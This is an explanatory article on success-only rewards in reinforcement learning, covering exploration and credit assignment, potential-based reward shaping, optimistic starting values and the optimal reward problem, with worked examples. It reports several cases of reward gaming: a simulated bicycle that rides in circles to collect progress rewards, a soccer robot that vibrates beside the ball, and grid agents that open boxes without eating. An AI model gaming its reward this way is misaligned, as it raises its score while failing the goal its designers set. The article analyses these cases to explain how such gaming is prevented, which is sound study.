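# Success-Only Rewards That State the Task Correctly but Fail to Train the Agent

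## What a success-only reward is and how an agent learns from one

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error from a numerical signal, the reward. For many tasks, the simplest reward rule a designer can write gives 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 at every other moment. This is a success-only reward, a form of sparse reward, which is any reward that is zero at nearly every step. When a task has a clear success condition, such as winning a game, getting a robot to put a peg in a hole, or writing a program that passes its tests, a success-only reward can specify exactly what the designer wants and leave the method open.

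An agent that never completes the task by chance gets zero reward whatever it does, so it learns nothing from a success-only reward, even one that specifies the goal correctly. Designers have often responded by adding rewards for progress, and agents have often found ways to collect those rewards without doing the task.

### States, policies and values

At each step the agent observes a state, which describes its situation, such as the position of the pieces on a board, and chooses an action. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, then produces a new state and a reward. If these depend only on the current state and action, researchers call the set-up a Markov decision process.

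A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses its actions, and it may choose them at random with fixed probabilities. The return is the total reward the agent collects in one attempt at the task. The agent tries to learn the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over many attempts. Designers often discount rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps later by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. When γ is 1, there is no discounting.

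A value function gives the expected return from each state under some policy. A related function, Q, gives the expected return from taking a particular action in a state and then following the policy. The best possible values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the best action in the next state. The monograph *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains that this breaks the choice of a many-stage policy into single-step choices, each made with knowledge of the value of what comes next.

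Q-learning keeps an estimate of Q for every state and action. After each step, it moves the estimate for the latest state and action part of the way toward the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly, making the actions of an attempt more probable in proportion to the return the attempt earned. In both methods, the learning rate α sets the size of each adjustment.

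### What the reward ranks

Suppose a task pays 1 on success and 0 otherwise, without discounting, and each attempt can succeed at most once. The return of an attempt is then 1 or 0, and its average is

expected return = 1 × P(success) + 0 × P(failure) = P(success).

A success-only reward ranks every policy by its probability of success, the bad policies as well as the best one. The gambler's problem, a textbook exercise that *RL value iteration* sets out, illustrates this. A gambler with between 1 and 99 units of capital stakes some or all of it on each toss of a coin, hoping to reach 100. The reward is 1 on reaching 100 and 0 on every other toss, so the value of each level of capital is exactly the probability of winning from there. If the coin wins 40% of the time and the gambler holds 50, staking everything on one toss wins with probability 0.4. Staking one unit at a time wins about once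 in 640 million tries, because the small losses accumulate. The reward ranks these two policies correctly and also measures how much better the first one is.

A reward is faithful when it ranks policies as the designer would. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) defines this formally. A reward function "realizes" an ordering of policies in a given environment when their expected returns from the start state put them in that order. A success-only reward meets this standard if the designer cares only about the probability of success and the test for success is correct. A designer who also cares about what the robot breaks on its way to the goal would rank policies differently than the reward does.

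Discounting changes the ranking. A success after T steps is now worth γ^T, so the return depends on both the chance of success and its speed. Suppose one policy always succeeds at step 100, and another succeeds at step 10 but only half the time. With γ = 0.99, the reliable policy earns 0.99^100, about 0.37, while the unreliable one earns more, half of 0.99^10, or about 0.45. With γ = 0.999, the reliable policy is ahead again, at 0.90 against 0.50. Designers often want some preference for speed. In a maze with no time limit, an agent that wanders at random eventually gets out, so without discounting it earns the same 1 as an agent that walks straight to the exit. A time limit would also separate the two. But discounting has another drawback in long tasks, because at γ = 0.99 a success a thousand steps away is worth about 0.00004 at the start.

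Some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward on single states and actions. Abel and colleagues prove this for three notions of a task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of whole courses of action. Their simplest example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is only the agent's position. In a smaller example, there are two states with the same two actions in each, and the designer accepts only the two policies that choose a different action in each state. Any reward that makes both policies optimal makes both actions optimal in each state, so the two policies that repeat an action become optimal too. The problem is not confined to contrived examples. When Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, some could not be expressed in nearly every setting they tried. They also give an efficient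 procedure that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. In the shorter version of the paper, they suggest that a negative answer may mean the state description is too poor for the task, which seems the practical lesson. In the grid example, a reward for matching the direction of the first move would work if the state also recorded that direction. A success-only reward avoids this problem as long as the state records whether the agent has succeeded.

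The points above concern what a reward defines. Following earlier work, Abel and colleagues distinguish two roles of reward, defining the task and leaving "bread crumbs" that let the agent learn it efficiently. They deliberately leave the second role for later.

### A lock with twenty choices

An agent is trying to open a lock with 20 positions. At each position, it can see where it is and chooses among 3 actions, one of which is right. The right action moves it to the next position, and a wrong one jams the lock and ends the attempt. The right action at position 20 opens the lock and gives a reward of 1. Every other action gives 0. This is a version of what theorists call a combination lock. *Foundations* presents the version with two actions per step as the classical example of a task where random exploration fails disastrously.

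The reward is faithful by the argument above, but random play opens the lock with probability 1/3^20, or about once in 3.5 billion attempts. At 1,000 attempts a second, that takes about 40 days on average, with a 37% chance of taking longer. Faster computers would shorten this wait, but they would not make much harder locks practical. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tests its method on a "diabolical" lock with 10 actions and 100 steps, where random play earns the best reward with probability 10^-100.

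What does the agent learn during those 40 days? A basic policy-gradient method estimates the direction of improvement from a batch of attempts:

estimate = average over attempts of (return × sum over steps of ∇ log π(action | state)).

Here π(action | state) is the probability that the policy gives to the chosen action, and ∇ log π is the direction of parameter change that raises this probability fastest. If every return in the batch is 0, every term is 0, and so is the estimate. Many methods first subtract the batch's average return, to reinforce attempts that did better than usual. That average is also 0, so the estimate is still zero, and the policy stays the same however many batches of failures the agent collects.

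The true gradient, which an infinite batch would give, is not quite zero. Suppose the policy has a numerical preference for each action at each position, and all preferences start equal. The derivative of the success probability with respect to the preference for a right action is then (2/3) × 3^-20, or about 2 × 10^-10. This slope points the right way, but no batch of ordinary size would detect it. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) proves more generally that, under mild conditions, the size of the policy gradient goes to zero as rewards become sparser. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistically Complete Exploration* (2020) describes the same situation as a mostly flat landscape, where a method that relies on a slope does something close to a random walk.

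Q-learning fares no better if its table starts at zero. Its update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)],

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions available there. On every step before the first success, r is 0, the best entry at the next state is 0 and the current entry is 0. The bracket is 0 and the table stays as it was.

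Suppose instead that the agent receives a reward of 1 for each right choice and always takes the action with the highest entry, breaking ties at random. At position 1 it needs three tries on average to find the right action. That action's entry then rises above zero, so the agent repeats it from then on. The agent jams the lock twice on average at each position, or 40 times in all, and opens it at around the 41st attempt. At 1,000 attempts a second, this takes about 0.04 seconds.

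However, the new reward's expected return is the average number of right choices, not the probability of opening the lock. A policy that opens the lock half the time and otherwise jams at position 1 earns 10 on average. A policy that always gets the first 19 choices right and misses the last earns 19 but never opens the lock. The best policy is still the one that opens the lock every time, so the change is harmless in this small example, but the new reward no longer ranks the other policies by how often they open the lock.

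A simpler fix is to leave the reward unchanged, start every entry of the table at 1 instead of 0, and set γ and α to 1. A wrong choice ends the attempt with no reward, so its entry drops to 0 and the agent avoids it afterwards. A right choice leads to a position whose best entry is still 1, so its own entry stays at 1. Each jam permanently rules out one of the 40 wrong actions, so the lock opens by the 41st attempt at the latest, even with a success-only reward. Earlier analyses had concluded that uninformed learners need exponential time on goal-reaching tasks. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) proved that the standard algorithms, including Q-learning, become tractable if the designer either changes the initial values or penalizes each action.

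The charge needs more care than the initial values. It is harmless where an attempt can end only at the goal, but in the lock a jam also ends the attempt. With a charge of 1 per choice, opening the lock would be worth 1 − 20 = −19 and jamming it at once would be worth −1, so the best policy would be to jam. Opening the lock remains the best policy only if the charge is below 1/19 per choice.

The zero-update argument therefore depends on both the reward and the learner. The agent could see how far it had got, but the basic policy gradient and the zero-started table ignored that information. If the agent could not see the jam and had to enter all 20 choices before finding out whether the lock opened, no choice of starting values would help. Even a search that never repeated a combination would need 1.7 billion attempts on average, or about 20 days.

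### Two obstacles

Success-only rewards fail in two ways. The agent may never succeed, which is a problem of exploration, or trying actions whose results are not yet known. Or it may succeed but be unable to tell which of its actions led to the success, which is the problem of credit assignment. Rewarding each right choice in the lock removed both problems at once, which makes them easy to confuse.

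*Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019) shows exploration failing on its own, in a combination lock task with some randomness. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, never collected any reward on the longer versions. With a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, it eventually succeeded, but only after many attempts. A deep Q-network, which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table, did well in the first variant of the task. The zero-update argument may not apply here, because a newly initialized network doesn't output exact zeros, and its arbitrary starting values may lead the agent to try different actions. The experiment doesn't settle whether this is why the network did well.

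How much exploration matters depends on the initial success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent succeeds before any training on the task. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a plain 0-or-1 reward was enough to train a video-generating model on mazes, which the model already solved fairly often. The same reward gave little useful signal on the puzzles FlowFree and Sokoban, where the model's success rate began near zero. The training method compared attempts within a group, so the model could learn only from groups that contained both successes and failures.

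Credit assignment becomes a problem in the lock only after the agent first opens it. With a table that starts at zero, the first success changes only the entry for the right action at position 20. The entry for position 19 changes when the agent next gets 19 choices right, which random play does once in 3^19 attempts, and so on back to the first position. Summed over all positions, the expected wait is about 60 days, including 40 to find the first success. An agent that stored the successful attempt and replayed it from the last step to the first would fill in the whole chain at once. The policy gradient avoids this delay because it credits all 20 choices of the successful attempt together, which is correct in this lock because every choice mattered.

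Suppose instead that only one of the 20 positions matters, that the other 19 accept anything, and that the agent learns the result only at the end. Random play now succeeds a third of the time, so exploration is not an obstacle. But one success doesn't show which of the 20 choices earned it, so the agent has to compare attempts. After five successes, on average about 0.2 irrelevant actions will have appeared every time by chance, and after ten successes about 0.001. A learner that records the actions in each success therefore needs only a few successes to identify the one that matters. The policy gradient instead raises the probability of all 20 choices after each success and relies on the errors cancelling over many attempts, which takes longer as attempts get longer and successes rarer.

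Real training runs can meet both obstacles at once. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning on language models, describes training a 14-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from software repositories. The model fixed a bug so rarely that nearly every group of attempts scored all zeros and gave no gradient. Earlier changes had made the run stable but did not help the model succeed, and when the run stopped at step 146, only about 5% of attempts passed any test. Even a successful attempt had about ten rounds of shell commands and only one reward at the end, so the reward did not distinguish the command that fixed the bug from the others.

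## Paying for progress, and the first guarantee against side effects, 1961–1999

### Credit for a delayed result

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, named the credit-assignment problem in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). His example was games such as chess, where each win depends on a great many decisions. He quoted Allen Newell, another founder of the field, who doubted that "win, lose or draw" held enough information for a program to learn anything in the time available. Newell proposed breaking the task into subgoals and reinforcing the steps that achieved them.

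Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), gives a more everyday example. An agent turns the handlebars slightly one way, then the other, then back, and receives a penalty because the bicycle has fallen over. Some of those turns caused the fall, and others may have delayed it. Even a penalty immediately after a turn doesn't show what the agent should have done instead. If the agent turned slightly to the right, perhaps it should have gone straight or turned harder.

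Richard Sutton published a partial answer in 1988. In the version that Randløv describes, the agent keeps a trace for each choice. The trace jumps when the agent makes that choice and then decays, typically halving in about 35 time steps. When a reward or penalty arrives, the agent assigns most of it to the choices with the largest traces. Gerald Tesauro used this family of methods to train a backgammon program that played over a million games against itself. By 1995 it was close to expert level, and later analysis showed that it handled one opening position better than the experts did.

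Newell's doubt did not apply to backgammon, at least with so many games available. Every game has a winner, so a program that plays itself always gets a win to learn from, however badly it plays. It only has to learn which moves helped. A robot that must reach a particular place may never succeed at all.

In 1994 Maja Mataric, who trained mobile robots to gather pucks, proposed a way around this. According to Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, she rewarded the agent for steps in the right direction as well as for achieving the final goal. This is an example of reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to speed up learning. The result is a dense reward, one that gives informative feedback at most steps.

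### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen, first trained an agent to balance on a simulated bicycle. It observed how far the bicycle leaned, how that lean was changing, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. At each step, it chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift its weight sideways. The only feedback was a penalty for falling over. On average, the agent fell about 500 times before it could ride for 1,000 seconds. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides was 7 metres.

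A penalty for falling is as sparse as a reward for reaching a goal, but an untrained agent receives it on every attempt. With discounting, a later fall is penalized less, so longer attempts earn higher returns and the agent can learn from the difference from the start. A reward for reaching a distant goal gives an untrained agent no such difference to learn from.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to keep a bicycle upright while riding it to a goal. They added a reward for riding toward the goal but at first gave no penalty for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles, because on each lap it earned rewards while approaching the goal and lost nothing while moving away. They eventually got the agent to the goal, but the circling bicycle became a standard example of gaming, which means raising the reward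 without doing what the designer wanted. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes another example from the same period, a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

Suppose the bicycle starts 10 metres from the goal, moves one metre per step, and earns 1 for arriving plus 1 for every step closer. Riding straight to the goal earns 11. Riding one metre forward and one metre back earns 1 every two steps, which passes 11 at step 23 and reaches 500 after 1,000 steps. With a time limit of 1,000 steps, the best plan is still to ride back and forth and arrive on the last step, for a total of 506. Discounting at γ = 0.99 limits the total for riding back and forth forever to about 50, but the straight ride earns only about 10.5. Arriving would have to earn about 45, instead of 1, for the straight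 ride to earn more.

The obvious repair is a penalty of 1 for each step away from the goal. Each round of the loop then earns 0, and the straight ride still earns 11. With a penalty of only half a point, each round would still earn half a point, and the agent would still prefer to go back and forth forever. The repair works because the rewards and penalties for movement add up to the net reduction in distance to the goal, which is zero for any path that returns to its starting point.

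### The potential-based shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any function of the state. Usually it is a guess at how promising the state is. On each step from s to s′, the agent receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

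This is potential-based shaping. In the repaired example, there is no discounting and the potential is minus the distance to the goal.

To see why it is safe, suppose an attempt passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. The discounted sum of the extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and every later term except the last. What remains is

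total extra reward = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If the attempt goes on forever, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so this changes the return of every policy by the same amount. The optimal policies therefore stay optimal. The order of the other policies doesn't change either, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out, so a faithful reward remains faithful after this kind of shaping.

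The same argument works from any state along the way. If Q* is the best possible value of an action under the original reward, its value under the shaped reward is

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s).

The subtracted term is the same for every action available in s, so the action with the highest value is the same as before.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, describes the guarantee as ensuring that no cycle through a sequence of states yields a net benefit. That is exactly right without discounting. With γ = 0.99 and minus the distance to the goal as the potential, moving from 10 metres to 9 gives an extra reward of 0.99 × (−9) + 10 = 1.09, and moving back gives −0.90. The loop now has a small positive net reward, and an agent that repeats it forever collects a discounted total of 10. But an agent that rides straight to the goal also collects 10 in extra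 rewards, plus the reward for arriving. The extra rewards give looping no advantage over any other policy.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Unless the designer can assume something more about the environment, any change other than adding a potential-based bonus or multiplying the reward by a positive constant may make a suboptimal policy look best. Other bonuses can still be harmless. A bonus of 1 for each right choice in the 20-position lock left the best policy unchanged, because the agent cannot go back and earn the same bonus twice. A designer who uses such a bonus has to check the particular environment for loopholes, which is unnecessary with a potential-based bonus.

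### When attempts end

The proof works only if the leftover term γ^N Φ(s_N) vanishes or is the same for every policy. Ng, Harada and Russell considered attempts that never end and attempts that end in one fixed final state. Many tasks can end in several different states, and then the agent's choices affect the leftover term.

Suppose the bicycle starts 10 metres from the goal, the potential is 10 minus the distance, and there is no discounting. The direct route reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a ditch one metre short of it. A careful route reaches the goal 60% of the time and otherwise ends in a fall at the start. With a reward of 1 for arriving, the careful route is better, by 0.6 to 0.5. With the potential added to the reward, a successful ride earns 11, a ride into the ditch earns 9 and a fall at the start earns 0, so the direct route scores higher, by 10 to 6.6.

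Grześ proposed fixing this in 2017 by setting the potential to zero in whatever state an attempt ends. The extra rewards then always add up to −Φ(s₀), which is 0 here, so the two routes are again worth 0.5 and 0.6. The last step cancels all the rewards the agent has received for progress. A successful ride collects 9 on the way to the last metre and then receives −9 along with the reward for arriving.

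Progress rewards that are taken back by the end of an attempt don't help the basic policy gradient, which uses only each attempt's total return. In the lock, suppose the potential is the number of right choices so far, set to zero at the end. An attempt that jams at position 19 then returns exactly 0, as does one that jams at position 1. If every attempt in a batch jams, the estimated gradient is zero, just as it was without shaping. The cancellation that preserves the ranking of policies also removes progress from the total. To benefit from shaping, a learner has to combine each step's reward with an estimate of the next state's value, as Q-learning does.

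### Shaping and starting values

What Q-learning gains from a potential turns out to be something the designer could have given it more simply. Wiewiora compares two Q-learners that go through the same experiences. The first receives the shaping rewards. The second receives none, but every entry in its table starts higher by Φ(s). On each step, the first learner corrects its entry in proportion to

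r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a).

The second learner's entries are Q + Φ, so its correction is proportional to

r + γ max [Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)],

which is the same quantity with the terms in a different order. The two tables start exactly Φ apart and receive identical corrections, so they stay Φ apart for the whole of training. Adding Φ(s) raises every action in a state equally. Any rule that chooses by the differences between entries, including always taking the highest one, therefore makes the same choices with either table. Wiewiora concludes that when the states can be listed in a table, the designer might as well set the starting values and leave the reward alone.

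With the potential above, the lock's entries at position k effectively start at k − 1. With γ and α set to 1, a wrong choice at position 1 leaves its entry at 0, the same as the untried ones, so the agent may repeat it and jams there twice on average. At each later position, a wrong choice drops its entry to 0, below the untried ones, so the agent doesn't repeat it and jams once on average. The agent therefore opens the lock at around the 22nd attempt, compared with about the 41st under the plain bonus for right choices.

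The agent doesn't keep opening the lock, though. The starting value at position 20 is 19 and opening the lock gives a reward of only 1, so after the first success the untried actions still look better than the right one. The agent works back through the positions and tries every wrong action it had skipped, jamming the lock about 19 more times on average. It eventually settles on the best policy, as the theorem implies it can, but the theorem doesn't cover what the agent does before then or how long it takes.

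Wiewiora warns that because a potential amounts to a set of starting values, a potential that sets them too low can bring back the exponential search times that Koenig and Simmons studied.

The most natural potential, minus the distance to the goal, can cause this kind of trouble. With γ = 0.99, an agent that stands still 10 metres from the goal receives a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 on every step. Suppose its action values all start at zero and it always picks the action with the highest value. If its first action there is to walk into a wall, the value of that action rises above zero and the agent keeps walking into the wall forever. The optimal policy hasn't changed, but this agent won't find it.

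Adding 20 to every potential solves the problem in this example. Standing still at 10 metres now gives a shaping reward of −0.1 per step, while moving a metre closer still gives +0.89. Müller and Kudenko show that the benefit of potential-based shaping depends on the starting values and the task's own rewards. They also derive how a constant shift can make shaping more effective without changing which states have higher potential.

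### How much the designer has to know

Ng, Harada and Russell suggested using the optimal value function V*, the expected return from each state under the best policy, as the potential when the designer knows it. Under the shaped reward, the best action in every state has a value of 0 and every worse action has a negative value, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead.

In the lock, without discounting, V* is 1 at every position and 0 once the attempt is over. A right choice earns nothing extra, and a jam immediately gives a reward of −1. By Wiewiora's result, this shaping is the same as the earlier fix of starting every entry at 1. The designer only needs to know that the lock can still be opened from every position, not the combination.

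In a maze with γ = 0.99, V* on each square is 0.99 raised to the number of steps to the exit. Anyone who can calculate this for every square already knows the shortest routes and doesn't need to train an agent, so designers approximate V* when they choose a potential. Ng, Harada and Russell give methods for building potentials from the distance to the goal and from subgoals, and report that these substantially reduced learning time. Approximations help least where they lead the agent the wrong way. If a wall stands between the agent and the exit, the straight-line distance favours squares next to the wall, and the agent may spend a long time there before finding the way around.

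### Exploration bonuses and subtasks

Later researchers have tried to extend the guarantee to rewards that are not a fixed score on states, in work that Forbes and colleagues review. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the potential may change over time without affecting the optimal policies, and that no choice of starting values can reproduce this kind of shaping. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn any extra reward on state transitions into a potential. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues found that this method protects only the first action of an attempt, and that later actions may be suboptimal. They proposed gradually reducing the extra reward to zero during training, which restores the guarantee but gives the agent less help as the reward shrinks.

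Exploration bonuses reward the agent for reaching states that it has rarely visited or could not predict, so the same state earns less on the tenth visit than on the first. The 1999 theorem doesn't cover these bonuses because they depend on the history of training and not just on the current state. Forbes and colleagues prove that potentials may depend on any variables, including the full record of earlier attempts, as long as attempts end and the potential meets a condition at the end of each one. They use this result to convert existing bonuses into a form that leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The conversion requires that the bonus at each step doesn't depend on what happens later. This excludes most "empowerment" bonuses, which reward an agent for keeping its future options open.

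Forbes and colleagues tested the conversion in two small grid worlds, DoorKey and Cliff Walking. It stopped the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and in some cases sped up training. They claim that an agent that has converged to an optimal policy cannot game the converted bonus. Like the original theorem, this claim does not cover what an agent does before it converges, and results from two small environments are not much evidence about larger ones.

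*ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) takes back the extra reward only when the agent succeeds. Its agents follow written instructions in BabyAI, a simulated grid world, such as putting a red ball next to a blue box. The task itself gives a reward only on completion. One classifier, trained on examples, detects when the agent has completed a simpler instruction such as "go to the red ball". A second learns which of these simpler instructions are relevant to the main one. It starts by treating all of them as relevant, then learns from the ones that successful attempts at the same task have in common. The agent earns a fixed bonus for each relevant instruction it completes, at most once per attempt. Mirchandani and colleagues added this limit to prevent circling like the bicycle's.

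When an attempt succeeds, the method subtracts the bonuses, adjusted for discounting, from the final reward. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 at step 20 of a 50-step success means a deduction of about 0.135 at the end, which equals the bonus when both are discounted to the start. A successful attempt therefore has the same return as it would with no bonuses. A failed attempt keeps its bonuses, so an agent that has never succeeded can still tell a failure that reached the ball from one that didn't. Potential-based shaping with a potential of zero at the end doesn't give a whole-attempt learner this information.

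The tradeoff is a weaker guarantee. Mirchandani and colleagues aim to keep the optimal policies unchanged wherever the task is solvable, but this depends on keeping the bonuses small. In the example of the two bicycle routes, suppose the agent earns a bonus of 0.3 for getting near the goal and keeps it only if the ride fails. The direct route is then worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, while the careful route is still worth 0.6, so the agent would prefer the worse route, as it would with any bonus above 0.2.

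## Giving the agent a reward other than the designer's goal, 2009–2023

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, advise designers to use the reward to state what the agent should achieve, not how. For example, they say a chess program should be rewarded for winning and not for taking pieces, because it might otherwise learn to take pieces and lose the game. A success-only reward fully follows this advice, while a reward for riding toward the goal does not. Potential-based shaping is a compromise because it gives hints but leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

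In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) asked which reward a designer should choose if all that matters is how well the agent ends up doing. They drew on evolution. Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, but an animal could hardly learn to survive from a reward that arrives only at each birth. Animals find food, play and exploration rewarding, probably because these helped their ancestors leave offspring.

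### The optimal reward problem

The designer first chooses a measure of how well the agent has done over its whole lifetime, which Singh, Lewis and Barto call fitness. It could be the number of meals eaten or locks opened. The designer also needs a set R of candidate rewards and a distribution P of environments in which the agent should do well. The optimal reward is

r* = arg max over r in R of E_{M∼P} E_{h∼⟨A(r), M⟩} [F(h)].

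Here A(r) is agent A learning from reward r, M is an environment drawn from the distribution P, h is the history of everything that happens while the agent learns in M, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. For each candidate reward, the designer averages the fitness over many environments and histories, then keeps the reward with the highest average.

The designer searches for the reward r that produces the agent with the highest fitness F. Within that search, the agent looks for a policy that earns a lot of r, without ever receiving F. Fitness covers the agent's whole lifetime, including its mistakes while learning, so a reward that leads to a good policy early can score higher than one that leads to a slightly better policy late.

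Suppose fitness is the number of times the 20-position lock opens in 1,000 attempts, and the agent is the Q-learner whose table starts at zero. With a success-only reward, the chance of even one success is about 1 in 3.5 million, so the score is almost certainly 0. With a reward of 1 for each right choice, the agent opens the lock at around the 41st attempt and every time after that, for a score of about 960. The per-choice reward is much better by this measure, even though it misranks some policies. If the table starts at 1 instead, the success-only reward also scores at least 960. The optimal reward therefore depends on the agent as well as the task.

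The reward that simply pays out fitness is always one of the candidates, so the best candidate can't do worse than it.

### The boxes experiment

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) describes in full an experiment in which the agent's reward differs from the designer's goal. The agent lives in a 6×6 grid, divided into four 3×3 rooms by walls with gaps in them. Two boxes occupy two of the grid's four corners for the agent's lifetime, so there are six possible environments. The agent can move in four directions, open a box, or eat.

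A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens it, the box stays half-open for one step, and the agent must eat the food during that step before it escapes. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. The agent is satiated for one step after eating and hungry at all other times. Its fitness is the number of times it eats.

The agent is a Q-learner with γ = 0.99 and starting values drawn at random between −0.001 and 0.001. It takes the action with the highest value, except when it occasionally acts at random. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 candidate rewards, each of which assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each combination of the agent's hunger and the state of the two boxes, regardless of the agent's location. They scored each candidate by the agent's average fitness over 200 sampled environments, using the learning rate and amount of random exploration that worked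 best for that candidate.

They ran the search under two conditions. In the "constant" condition, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contained food. In the "step" condition, it lived for 20,000 steps, with no food for the first 10,000, so nothing the agent did in the first half could raise its fitness.

The table gives the winning rewards. A food-only reward has just two values, one for being satiated and a lower one for being hungry.

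| State | Constant: best reward | Constant: best food-only | Step: best reward | Step: best food-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one open, one closed | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
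| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In both conditions, the best reward function rewards the agent for opening boxes. In the constant condition, it gives a positive reward of 0.1 or 0.2 for a half-open box. In the step condition, it gives a penalty of 0.01 for a half-open box and 0.05 for other hungry states, so a half-open box is better by 0.04.

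The advantage is clearest in the step condition. During the first half, an agent with the food-only reward receives −0.01 on every step, whether it opens a box or walks into a wall, so it learns nothing about where the boxes are or what they are for. An agent with the best reward spends that time learning to reach and open the boxes. When food appears, it eats at a nearly steady rate from the start, while the food-only agent improves gradually.

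Rewarding the agent for opening the box also helps when food is available from the start. An agent choosing at random among its six actions beside a closed box has a 1 in 6 chance of opening it, but only a 1 in 36 chance of opening it and eating on the next step. The reward for opening lets the agent learn to open the box before it has managed to eat.

The best rewards are also higher for a meal eaten while both boxes are open, which favours an agent that alternates between the boxes. An agent that feeds at only one box always eats with the other closed, because a closed box stays closed until the agent opens it. An agent that takes ten steps between meals at alternate boxes finds the previous box still open about 35% of the time. Alternating is the better policy in most of these environments, since the trip between boxes takes fewer than 10 steps on average. The agent with the best food-only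 reward mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close.

Agents trained on some of the other candidate rewards kept both boxes open more often than the winner's agents did, but they often opened a box without stopping to eat. This is a small-scale case of gaming the reward. The search rejected these candidates because it scored every agent on meals.

Testing each of 54,000 candidate rewards for 200 lifetimes of 10,000 steps takes over 100 billion simulated steps, and that covers only one choice of learning rate and exploration rate. This is possible in a tiny grid but not on a robot. Later researchers had language models write the candidates instead of listing them all. But any such search needs at least one candidate with which the agent sometimes succeeds. If every agent ends its life with no meals, all the candidates score zero, and the designer can't rank them because of the same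 sparse feedback that kept the agent from learning.

### Two faithful rewards with different results

The most telling comparison in the experiment is between two kinds of food-only reward. One kind gives the agent exactly 0 when it is hungry. The other may give it a negative number. Over a lifetime of T steps with n meals, a reward of c for being satiated and d for being hungry adds up to

cn + d(T − n) = dT + (c − d)n.

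The agent can't change the number of steps, T, so more meals always mean a higher total as long as the reward for being fed, c, is larger than the reward for being hungry, d. Rewards with d slightly below zero and rewards with d at zero are therefore equally faithful to the designer's goal and rank all policies in the same order. Discounting doesn't change this, because adding a constant to every reward shifts every policy's return by the same amount. Yet the best reward with d slightly below zero did far better than the best one with d at zero.

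The penalty for hungry steps changes how the agent explores. The agent's value estimates all start near 0. With a penalty of 0.005 per hungry step, the estimate for an action that doesn't lead to food falls slightly each time the agent tries it, until other actions look better and the agent tries those instead. Without a penalty, the estimates stay within the random noise they started with, so the agent follows whichever actions happened to start highest and depends on random moves to find a box.

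Singh and colleagues say only that this is presumably the reason, but the algebra supports this explanation. With γ = 0.99, subtracting 0.005 from every reward is the same as potential-based shaping with a potential of 0.5 in every state, because 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.005. By Wiewiora's result, the agent with rewards of 0.7 and −0.005 makes the same choices as one with rewards of 0.705 and 0 whose starting values are all 0.5 higher.

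A starting value of 0.5 is optimistic compared with never eating, which is worth 0, but not compared with a meal every ten steps, which is worth about 7. Once the agent can feed itself reliably at one box, untried actions no longer look attractive. This may be why the agent with the food-only reward settled beside one box and never learned to use both.

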